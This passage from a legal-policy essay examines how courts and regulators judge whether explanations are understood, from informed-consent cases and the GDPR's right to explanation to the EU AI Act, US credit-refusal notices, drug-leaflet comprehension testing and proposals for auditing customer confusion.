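The claim that the standard is predictable is weaker. The judges in *Montgomery* conceded that dropping the Bolam test would make lawsuits harder to predict, but accepted this in order to protect patients. Those in *Canterbury* saw no clear line between significant and insignificant risks. They cited earlier cases in which one doctor had to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss but another was not liable for failing to disclose a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. Those cases were decided before the *Canterbury* rule existed, but a doctor who read all the cases would still not have known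 which risks to disclose. In general, the more closely the imagined reader resembles the actual one, the harder it is for a firm to know in advance what it must say.

### What judges assume about readers

The bigger weakness is that judges have to guess what their imagined reader would understand. Critics had doubted whether lay patients could understand what doctors told them about risk. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit answered in a footnote that "it must be the exceptional patient" who can't follow a plain explanation at least roughly, but it cited no measurement of what patients understood. Researchers have since tested many patients on what they had consented to, so the court's claim can be checked.

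British judges have made a similar shift in their assumptions. In 1985 Lord Diplock made an exception for educated men like himself. Thirty years later the UK Supreme Court called it "manifestly untenable" to treat patients in general as incapable of understanding medical matters. This was more respectful and probably closer to the truth, but the judges offered little support for it. They pointed out that patients can look things up on the internet, and that the law requires leaflets in medicine packs on the premise that citizens can understand them. Lawmakers' assumption is weak evidence that citizens can. Readers in the experiment by Pander Maat and colleagues often looked in the wrong place even in a leaflet that followed the official template.

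Judges can disagree about what a real person would have decided, even after hearing her evidence. Montgomery testified that she would have asked for a caesarean if she had known of the risk and judged it significant. McLellan agreed that she would have, "as would any diabetic today". The trial judge nevertheless decided that Montgomery would have gone ahead with a vaginal birth, and the first appeal court upheld him. The Supreme Court found that she would probably have had the caesarean. The courts differed partly because the trial judge had overlooked some of McLellan's evidence and asked about the wrong risk. Even so, their disagreement about a woman who testified is a reason not to be too confident in predictions about a hypothetical reader.

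The US version is somewhat better because jurors are lay people. But jurors in a case like Canterbury's will have heard experts explain the operation and will know that it went wrong. Although a juror can say whether she would have wanted to hear about a 1% risk of paralysis, she can no longer judge whether she would have understood the surgeon's explanation the first time.

Another limit of materiality is that it determines which facts a document must contain but does little to ensure that the wording makes them clear. A lender could disclose every material fact and still put the income cap in a subordinate clause on page three. *Montgomery* requires comprehensible information and *Hughes* requires actual understanding, but neither gives a way to measure whether a reader has understood.

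### Where courts accept surveys

In disputes over advertising, courts do look at what real people understood. A US company that sues a rival over a literally true but misleading advertisement usually has to show with a survey that a substantial share of consumers took away a false message. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted 15% as substantial. The dispute was partly about a heartburn medicine labelled "Night Time Strength", which some people took to be specially made for heartburn at night. In careful surveys, researchers also show a second group the advertisement without the disputed words, so that they can subtract the share of people who would have given the wrong answer anyway.

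European judges rely more on their own view. In a 1998 case about egg labelling, the European Court of Justice told national courts to consider an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A judge can normally decide alone what such a person would expect, but may order a survey or an expert report if the question is particularly difficult.

A survey works for an advertisement because thousands of people see the same words. Nobody could have repeated Montgomery's conversations with her doctor with other patients. A refusal letter that a computer fills in from a template is more like the advertisement. A court could show the lender's letter to a few hundred people and ask them whether a pay rise alone would get the applicant her loan.

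## What the law requires of explanations of AI decisions

If a computer refuses someone credit in the European Union, they can seek an explanation under data protection law and, with some complications, the AI Act. In the United States, they can use a credit statute from the 1970s. Each of these laws specifies some of what an explanation must contain or describes a reader who should be able to follow it, and several do both. None requires a firm to prove that anyone understood the explanation.

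### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can still make such decisions if, for example, it needs them for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires that information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

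The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights by itself. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether anyone had a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

In this case, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. D&B gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

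The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to disclose more. D&B went to court, pleading trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It then provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK challenged the city before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert's list contained:

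- the personal data D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

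The intervals may sound pedantic, but a list of them would have shown the invented lender's applicant the cap on income points.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled CK to this much. Other language versions of the GDPR use words that mean useful, relevant or important where the English says "meaningful", and the judges decided that the term covers all of these as well as intelligibility. They also held that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest automated decisions. CK therefore had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that D&B had actually applied to her data.

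This right did not require everything on the expert's list. In paragraph 59, the judges held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. In paragraph 62, they suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

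For the invented lender, "Without the debt collection account, we would have accepted you" might therefore be enough. But the judges didn't specify which counterfactuals a firm has to give, so although a lenient court could accept that sentence alone, a strict one could require the lender to add that no pay rise would have changed the result, since paragraph 62 refers to the extent to which different data would have mattered.

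The ruling doesn't ban formulas. The judges objected to a firm sending only a complex one, so a table of points that people can add up, like SCHUFA's, may well be acceptable.

They were clearer about fidelity, requiring D&B to explain how it produced the rating that led to the refusal and why that rating differed from the score it had sent her. An explanation of a different calculation is not enough, even if it is easy to follow.

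### One explanation for the applicant and another for the court

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a general rule, because it requires someone to weigh the interests in each case. Under paragraph 76 of the judgment, a firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

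In practice this can produce two explanations. CK gets a short one that she can follow. A judge or official, with an expert's help if necessary, gets the formula and the other people's scores, and can check whether the short one is true. This division seems sensible, because CK could see that a very good score didn't fit with a refusal but couldn't find out what had happened. The weakness is that a judge or official checks the explanation only if someone pursues the matter. CK did so over €10 a month, and more than five years after she had won in Austria, the Court of Justice sent her case back to Vienna for judges there to apply its ruling.

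The Court also didn't specify how to check whether the short explanation is intelligible. It required firms to take measures so that people can fully understand the information they receive, but didn't say whether the explanation must be intelligible to CK herself or to a typical customer. A judge would presumably decide by reading the text. The EU's data protection authorities were more specific in their 2018 guidelines on transparency, where "intelligible" means that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information. A firm that is unsure can test its text on a panel of users, but the guidelines don't require this.

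The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that this is one reason many scholars doubt the right would be effective. The Court of Justice eased this limit in 2023 by holding that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that the lender draws strongly on.

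Borrowers also have a more specific right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. If a lender assesses a borrower's creditworthiness by automated means, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the directive's wording is similar enough to the GDPR's that the GDPR can guide what the explanation must contain, though not everyone accepts this.

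### Who has to understand what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, who use one in their work. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, but leaves out the detection of financial fraud. A customer therefore has no rights under these rules when the fraud system described earlier blocks her payment.

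| Article | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Start date (Annex III systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | The system's output and how to use it | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Staff who oversee the system | What it can and can't do, and when to override it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The same staff | Enough to be competent for the task | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but disputable |

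According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider's instructions must include at least the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also be "comprehensible to deployers". Deployers range from banks with their own data scientists to small employers who have bought a program for sorting CVs, and a provider doesn't have to test its instructions on either.

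Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A bank's record that a loan officer attended a course is weak evidence that he would notice a wrong score.

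Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so fully automated loan refusals remain largely a matter for the GDPR. Article 86 adds most when a loan officer uses an AI-generated score to make the decision.

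In July 2026, EU lawmakers amended the Act so that it no longer requires a set level of understanding, even among staff. Article 4 had obliged firms to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), firms only have to take measures to support its development, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change.

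### When the AI Act's duties start

All four articles in the table were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation keeps that as the general date and postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2 and Article 26 is in Section 3, so they now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so on the plain text of the timetable it has applied since August 2026.

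A bank that doesn't want to explain an AI decision could argue that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, in Section 1, don't apply yet.

The other argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The provision makes an exception for practices the Act prohibits, but not for Article 86. Taken literally, it would exempt the bank from Article 86 for as long as it used an old system unchanged. Public authorities would have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

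CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers and promoted by Microsoft, describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the duties in Chapter III. That reading would leave Article 86 intact. It also fits the lawmakers' stated reasons for the delay, that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, since a bank hardly needs a technical standard to explain a refusal. Still, the literal wording favours the bank, so an applicant who relies on Article 86 today would be taking a risk.

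EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that the exemption also gives providers an incentive to put systems on the market before the deadline to avoid the high-risk duties.

Until December 2027, Article 26 won't require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. So even if Article 86 does apply before then, someone refused a loan by a loan officer may have a right to ask about a system she doesn't know exists.

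### What consumer organisations want from Article 86

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense in Article 86 as in *Dun & Bradstreet*. It wants official guidelines that tell deployers how to comply. It says firms should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and a firm that believes it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed time. People should be able to ask for an explanation and then, if the explanation suggests a breach, take it to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. If guidelines are not enough, BEUC wants lawmakers to consider clarifying the law.

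Explanations given without a request would also reach people who don't know that an AI system was involved. BEUC's demand about content is harder to meet, because it wants explanations to enable consumers to recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight. Finding such faults is work for an auditor like Sam, and a letter that gave April the material Sam needs would no longer be concise. BEUC doesn't ask firms to test whether consumers can recognise a breach from the explanations.

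### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a credit application must send an adverse action notice. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to tell her that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The duty is the same whether a person or a machine made the decision, so US lenders and applicants don't need to argue about what "solely automated" means.

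The official commentary on Regulation B adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the reasons given must be factors the lender actually considered. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must give the true reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The rule therefore requires specific and faithful reasons but does little to ensure that the applicant understands them. Notices must be clear and conspicuous, but Regulation B doesn't specify what kind of reader they must be clear to.

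Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons, because the commentary accepts a comparison either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose the people whom the invented lender only just accepts earn £30,000 on average, have no collection accounts and use half of their available credit, which gives them 55 points. Compared with them, the refused applicant falls short only on the collection account. Now suppose the average applicant has the same figures as the well-off customer with 76 points. Compared with that average, the refused applicant also falls short on income and credit in use, so the lender could list income as a reason, as the feature attribution based on that customer did.

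The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex to yield specific ones. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the government's sample form if that isn't the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of what she bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The circulars interpret existing law, so lenders would have to give specific reasons even without them.

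### Newer rules in the UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. They allow firms to make significant automated decisions in more circumstances than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human played a meaningful part in it, so the rules still apply to a lender whose loan officer approves every score without looking.

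People in the UK can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in an AI decision, but British courts don't have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet*. The Consumer Duty, a financial regulation, comes closer to requiring lenders to have evidence that customers understand.

California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Firms that already automate such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. When a consumer asks, the firm must describe the system's logic well enough for her to understand how it used her data to produce its output. What the explanation must contain therefore depends more on the reader than it does under the US credit rules, although the firm itself judges whether she could understand it. The rules will probably help rejected job applicants like April more than borrowers, because California's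 privacy law exempts much of the personal data that banks hold.

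## The view that readers must be shown to understand

On this view, an explanation is adequate only if real readers have passed a comprehension test on it. EU law requires more of drug companies than of lenders in this respect. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must send the authorities evidence that ordinary people could find their way around the package leaflet and understand it. A rule of this kind is a performance standard, which sets the result, such as the share of readers who must understand, and lets the firm choose how to reach it.

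### How drug companies test a leaflet

For medicines authorised since the end of October 2005, the leaflet must "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups", and the company must give the authorities the results. The law doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) describes one as an example and accepts others if the company can justify them. Raynor, Blackwell and Middleton, who all work for a company that sells user tests of this kind, write in *What do writers need to know about user testing?* that such testing has become the industry standard in practice.

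The company first finds at least 20 people who can imagine needing the medicine. It must leave out doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The Commission suggests including people who don't use written documents at work and people who find reading difficult, because a leaflet that works for them will work for everyone. For some medicines the right readers are carers, such as the parents of a sick child. Raynor and colleagues also avoid people who already know the subject, since they could answer from memory. One of their panels included a stand-up comedian, a bus driver and a retired cleaner.

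Next, the company writes a set of questions, usually 12 to 15, along with the correct answers. The questions test whether people can find the important information, understand it and say what they would do, for example after missing a dose. The wording must differ from the leaflet's so that nobody can answer just by matching words. The Commission forbids trivial questions that a company includes only to be sure of passing. An interviewer asks the questions aloud in random order, watches how the person searches, and asks for answers in the person's own words where possible. The interview should take no more than 45 minutes.

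The company tries out the questions on three to six people. It then tests the leaflet itself, rewrites the parts that cause trouble and tests again with new people until a group of ten gives satisfactory answers. Finally, it tests the same version on ten more.

The pass mark is based on 90% of participants finding the information and 90% of those understanding it, which makes 81%, or about 16 people out of 20. The leaflet has to reach 16 on every question, and the company can't average the results across questions. Averaging could let a leaflet pass even if most people missed a life-saving warning.

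Using the official template doesn't excuse a company from testing, so EU regulators in effect treat a list of required contents as necessary but not sufficient. However, a company can sometimes rely on a test of a similar leaflet, and it normally has to test only one language version, so a Greek patient may get a careful translation of a leaflet that only English speakers have tried. Passing the test also may not guarantee that patients can find what they need, given how often people looked in the wrong place in the real leaflet that Pander Maat and colleagues used.

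The EU has just reformed its medicines law, and the new legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The European Commission's 2023 draft kept the duty to consult patients about the leaflet, and the existing rules on testing apply in any case until the new ones replace them. The format will change, with packs containing both a paper leaflet and electronic information, for example through a QR code. BEUC's *Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines* explains that member states will be able to drop the paper version after consulting patients' organisations and health professionals, but that patients can then ask the pharmacy for a free printout. Companies currently have to test a full mock-up, in the same colours and on the same paper as the real leaflet. A good result on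 paper is weak evidence of how people will search the same text on a phone, so digital leaflets will need their own tests.

### How hard the leaflet test is to pass

Suppose that 90% of the public would answer a question correctly, and the company picks 20 people at random. The chance that exactly *k* of them get it right is

C(20, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 20. Adding up the results for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 people gives 96%. The same calculation for other shares of the public shows how quickly the chance of passing falls.

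| Share of the public who would answer correctly | Chance of passing on one question | Chance of passing on 15 such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Practically none |
| 70% | 24% | Practically none |
| 80% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 96% | 52% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 96% |

So if 90% of people understand each point in a leaflet, it still fails about half the time, and a company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to aim for about 95%. The last column is a little too pessimistic because it treats the questions as independent. The same weak readers tend to get several questions wrong, which makes a leaflet somewhat more likely to pass on all of them.

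The test is lenient in other ways. If 16 out of 20 people answer a question correctly, the true share of the public who understand could easily be 70%, and even 60% is just about possible. The test also allows four wrong answers per question. Over 15 questions, that is 60 wrong answers, or an average of three per participant, so a leaflet can pass even if none of the 20 people understood all of it.

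A company can also improve its odds by repeating the test. A question that 70% of the public would get right normally has a 24% chance of passing. If the company keeps testing the same leaflet on new groups of ten until at least eight people in one group answer correctly, a final group of ten will bring the total to at least 16 about half the time. An attentive official could spot this, because the company has to submit every version it tested, along with the answers.

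Raynor and colleagues would reply that the test is meant to find faults so that a good writer can fix them, not to measure the public's understanding. In their experience of more than 20,000 interviews, a serious problem shows up in the first two or three. They borrow the comparison of a creaking staircase, where you don't need a representative sample of people to find the creak. This is right about big problems. If a sentence misleads 40% of readers, there is a 78% chance that it will mislead at least one of the first three people tested, and a group of ten will almost certainly reveal it. But if it misleads 5% of readers, which would be 50,000 people for a medicine with a million users, a group of ten will miss it 60% of the time.

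The leaflet test is therefore more useful for improving a text than for certifying it. Still, unlike a checklist or an imagined reader, it gives companies a reason to look for misunderstandings before patients suffer from them.

### Medicines that Americans buy without a prescription

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that people can use it safely without a doctor. It may need up to three kinds of study. In a label comprehension study, people read the label and answer questions about it. In a self-selection study, they decide whether the drug is suitable for them, and researchers compare their choice with their medical history. In an actual-use study, they buy the drug and take it at home.

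The FDA has no single pass mark for drug labels. Companies set a target for each message on the label, and the target has to be higher when a misunderstanding could do more harm. According to law professor Lauren Willis's *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the FDA has rejected drugs when 24% of people wrongly decided that they could take them and accepted drugs when 5% did. It has not explained where between those figures it draws the line, whereas companies in the EU know what they have to achieve.

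But the American studies give better evidence about the public. They usually include hundreds of people, some of whom the company recruits because they have limited literacy, which it checks with a short reading test. Companies also usually allow for chance by comparing the target with the lower end of the margin of error. If a company tested only 20 people and had to show in this way that at least 80% of the public understood a message, all 20 would need to answer correctly.

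For some drugs, no label is likely to be good enough. Under a rule that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company can sell such a drug without a prescription if customers must first meet an extra condition, such as completing a questionnaire on a website. A customer might enter her age, her blood pressure and the other medicines she takes, and the software would refuse the sale if the drug could harm her. She still has to understand the questions and answer them truthfully, but she no longer has to work out from the label whether the drug is safe for her.

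Willis thinks all these studies stop too early. In the actual-use study done before the FDA allowed over-the-counter sales of ibuprofen, fewer than 8% of people exceeded the daily dose. In a later poll about non-prescription medicines, a third of Americans said they took more than the recommended dose. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the poll wasn't limited to ibuprofen, but there are good reasons to expect misuse to increase over time. People become less careful with a familiar product, and advertisements stop explaining specific risks once a drug no longer needs a prescription. A short study also can't detect long-term misuse. None of the actual-use studies for the heartburn drug omeprazole lasted more than four weeks, although many people take drugs of this type for far longer than the label allows.

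### Testing a firm's own customers

Willis wants regulators to use performance standards for ordinary consumer contracts, and to keep testing after the product is on sale. She compares this with pollution law. A regulator can order a factory to install a particular filter, or it can limit the factory's emissions, measure them regularly and let the factory decide how to comply. Disclosure rules are like requiring the filter, while a comprehension standard would be like limiting emissions.

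Her main example is the overdraft fee. When an American makes a debit card purchase that exceeds their bank balance, the bank may cover the shortfall and charge a fee. In one large dataset, the median fee was $34, the median purchase that triggered it was $24, and people typically repaid the money within three days. Treated as a loan, that is an annual interest rate of more than 17,000%. Banks had to disclose the fee and get the customer's agreement to the service, but over half of the people who paid such fees didn't believe they had agreed.

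Under Willis's proposal, a bank might have to show that at least 80% of the customers who pay an overdraft fee know about the fee and its amount when they decide to make the purchase that triggers it. An auditor would contact a random sample of people who had just paid the fee and ask which of their recent purchases had overdrawn the account and what the bank had charged. A bank that fell short might have to refund fees, while one that did well could wait longer for its next test. The bank could reach 80% by texting customers, putting a warning on the card reader or simplifying its fees. The bank would pay for the audit, but the auditor would be assigned at random. Willis wants to avoid the conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, when they depended on the firms whose products they rated.

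She summarises the proposal in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She also cites the Arleen Hughes case there as an early American example of requiring that clients really understand.

The case for testing customers rather than volunteers is that people behave differently in a laboratory. *Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018) describes an experiment with a new mortgage disclosure form. In a quiet room, the form helped people see whether the interest rate was fixed or adjustable. When the experimenter made small talk, the improvement disappeared. In another study, which Willis cites, a reminder about privacy made people more careful with their data, but a 15-second delay before they chose cancelled the effect.

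A firm that benefits from confusion can create such conditions deliberately. When the phone company AT&T added a contract clause that kept customers from suing it in court, it used market research to design an envelope and cover letter that would stop most people from reading further. A laboratory test of the clause would not have detected the effect of the envelope and letter.

In *Putting Disclosure to the Test*, Talia Gillis makes a similar objection to official tests of disclosures. According to the Consumer Law & Policy Blog, she looked at how the EU tested information about investment funds and how US officials tested new mortgage forms, and concluded that both had ignored what real financial transactions are like.

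The same criticism applies to the EU leaflet test. The interviewer hands someone the leaflet and tells her what to look for, but at home she may never unfold it. Likewise, a paid volunteer will probably read a refusal letter more calmly than someone who has just learned she can't buy a car.

Testing real customers is difficult too. Many refused applicants would ignore a lender's survey, and those who replied might well be the more confident ones. Firms could pay people to take part, as Willis suggests, but that would only partly solve the problem. A customer test also measures what people know, wherever they learned it. In a survey of Facebook users, over three-quarters said they had never read the terms of service, yet a majority gave the right answer on 21 of 25 points about privacy. Willis wouldn't mind, because she cares about whether people have the knowledge. But a lender that wanted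 to know whether its letter worked would also have to test people who hadn't seen it.

### Where to set the limit

In 2018 Willis and colleagues developed the idea further for Australia's financial regulator, which was considering whether it was feasible. They define a confusion audit as a test of a representative sample of a firm's customers, run by independent experts. A confusion cap is the largest share of customers who can get a key fact wrong without the firm breaking the law.

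The regulator would first have to choose the key facts. Willis and colleagues would limit these to prices and restrictions on what the customer gets, because firms will advertise the advantages themselves. The regulator would then have to decide what counts as confusion. Not knowing whether there is a fee is different from being sure there isn't one, and a firm may have misled the customer or merely profited from a mistake she had already made. After that, the regulator would set the cap, choose a testing method, and fix the penalties and rewards.

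Setting the cap is the hardest part. Ideally a regulator would raise the standard until the cost of informing one more customer exceeded the benefit, but Willis concedes that nobody can put a monetary value on the freedom to make an informed choice. Among the alternatives she considers is setting the cap at the share of informed customers needed to force firms to improve their products for everyone. That share might be only 10% if all customers get the same deal, but far more if a firm can identify the uninformed ones and charge them extra. A regulator could also require each firm to match the average of its competitors, which would achieve little in a market where hardly anyone understands the product. Or it could require firms to match what officials had achieved in the laboratory. This standard can also be low, since in one test of an official privacy notice only just over 40% of people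 could pick the bank that shared less of their data and give an accurate reason.

The first of these methods doesn't suit refused borrowers well. The lender has already turned them down, so they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. A regulator would have to justify the cap by what applicants need to contest the decision or reapply.

Audits of customers become more useful as firms personalise what they send. If software writes a different message for each person, testing every message is impractical, and testing one shows little about the rest. Willis and colleagues conclude that regulators should look at what customers end up believing. The same problem would arise if lenders let AI write individual refusal letters.

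### What the UK Consumer Duty requires

The UK has adopted part of this approach. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms to communicate in a way that their customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, a firm must test its communications before it sends them and monitor their effects afterwards, and it must act if it finds that customers are misunderstanding them. To decide whether a test is appropriate, the firm must consider factors such as how much harm a misunderstanding could do.

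The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the Duty, sets no pass mark or sample size for testing. A firm may ask comprehension questions, compare how people respond to two versions of a letter, or hold a focus group. When a firm's staff deal with a customer individually, they must, where appropriate, ask whether the customer has understood, but this shows only what the customer says they understand. The firm usually runs the tests itself, but it must be able to show the FCA evidence of the results.

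A lender could reasonably test its refusal letters, or decide that letters about missed payments matter more and spend its money on those instead. The FCA has published a guest article by Willis, *Is time up for mandated disclosure?*, but the Duty requires much less than she proposes.

| | EU medicine leaflets | US non-prescription drugs | UK Consumer Duty | Willis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
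| Who takes the test | 20 potential users | Usually hundreds of people, some with limited literacy | Up to the firm | A random sample of the firm's customers |
| When | Before approval | Before approval | Before sending, where appropriate, with monitoring afterwards | Regularly, after real transactions |
| Who runs it | The company or a contractor | The company or a contractor | Usually the firm | An independent auditor, assigned at random |
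| Pass mark | 16 out of 20 on every question | Depends on the risk | None | Set by the regulator, for example 80% |

### Passing the test without informing anyone

Firms will look for ways to pass comprehension tests without informing anyone. Willis recalls that when regulators first measured air pollution at ground level, factories built taller chimneys, which lowered the readings without reducing emissions.

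The equivalent here would be to teach customers the answers. Willis doesn't mind if a bank publishes them, because a customer who has learned that the overdraft fee is $34 knows what she needs to know. The problem is questions that people can answer correctly without understanding anything. If the right answer is always "yes", for example, a firm can train its customers to click "yes". She therefore recommends mixing in questions about things the firm doesn't do and phrasing others in the negative. Regulators should also interview a few customers in depth to check whether the test still measures what it should.

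Testing whether readers understand works better for a fee than for a reason, because knowing the amount of a fee is more or less the same as understanding it. A refused loan applicant can memorize the sentence "income points stop at 30" and still believe that a big enough pay rise would get her the loan. The test would need a new, unseen case each time, because otherwise lenders would start putting the answer in the refusal letter.

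A firm could also pass by choosing its customers. If people with weak reading skills bring down its score, it could stop advertising to them. Willis takes this seriously but points out that the present system already favours good readers, who make the most of disclosures while other people's mistakes help to pay for their cheap accounts. One of her suggestions is to test mainly the most vulnerable customers. That would deal with unrepresentative samples but give firms a stronger reason to avoid those customers, and with credit, being avoided may harm them more than getting a confusing letter.

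### What it costs to make people understand

In the most discouraging example, from the early 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the makers of Hawaiian Punch of giving the impression that the drink was mostly juice. In a settlement, the company agreed to keep informing the public until one of three targets was met. The easiest was for 67% of all fruit-drink consumers to know that the drink contained less than 20% juice. The other two required 80% of prospective customers or 95% of recent buyers to know this.

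The company printed the juice content, "not less than 11%", on the packaging. It took ten years to meet the first target and did not meet the others in that time. Even among people who had recently bought the drink, only about 70% knew the juice content. If it takes a decade to teach people one simple number, there seems little hope of teaching them how a credit score works.

Willis replies that the company had no particular reason to hurry, since it lost little by missing the targets. A company that had to pay for every year of delay might have written a catchy jingle or put more juice in the drink. There is also evidence that small changes can help. Willis and colleagues describe a credit card website where only about a third of people realised they would pay a fee for transferring a balance. After researchers added a slider that showed the fee for different amounts, nearly three-fifths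 did, which is a big improvement but would still fail an 80% standard.

Willis also expects firms to pass the cost of auditors on to customers, and she admits that enforcement would probably cost regulators more than they now spend on disclosure rules. She allows for exemptions for small firms. But she argues that a few cheap questions can achieve a lot. Before the 2008 crisis, many Americans with adjustable-rate mortgages didn't know that their payments would change, or by how much, and two questions would have been enough to reveal this.

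In medicine, testing each final version of a leaflet with 20 participants takes at most 15 hours of interviews. This costs very little compared with developing a drug, and a bank that sends the same letter to thousands of people could afford it. Regular audits of real customers would be a much greater burden, particularly for a small lender.

### When understanding is not enough

Willis herself makes the most serious concession, writing in her blog post that comprehension may often be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for people to get a good deal. Gillis raises the same problem when she criticises official tests for assuming that people who understand more will choose better.

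Plenty of evidence suggests that understanding isn't sufficient. In the poll about medicines, the people who took more than the recommended dose did so knowingly, because they thought a larger dose would work better. In an experiment with investment funds, even MBA students who knew they should ignore past returns and look at costs failed to do so. Someone who urgently needs cash may fully understand the terms of a ruinous loan and still sign, and over a third of payday borrowers in one survey said they would have taken a loan on any terms.

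Understanding is not always necessary. People dry their hair safely without knowing what protects them if the dryer falls into water. For such cases, Willis proposes suitability standards, which require a firm to show that its products suit the people who use them, whether or not those people understand the products. The FDA's questionnaire works in a similar way. Willis also accepts that many people would prefer not to learn about their financial products at all.

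These points weigh less against testing explanations of refusals than against testing what buyers know. A shopper needs to understand a fee so that she can choose better, and if she still chooses badly, the explanation has failed. A refused applicant is also entitled to contest the decision, and she can hardly do that without knowing what it was based on. Comprehension is therefore closer to necessary for her, but it still isn't sufficient. A test of comprehension alone would count her refusal letter as a success even if she understood that a stranger's debt was on her file but never found the time to dispute it.

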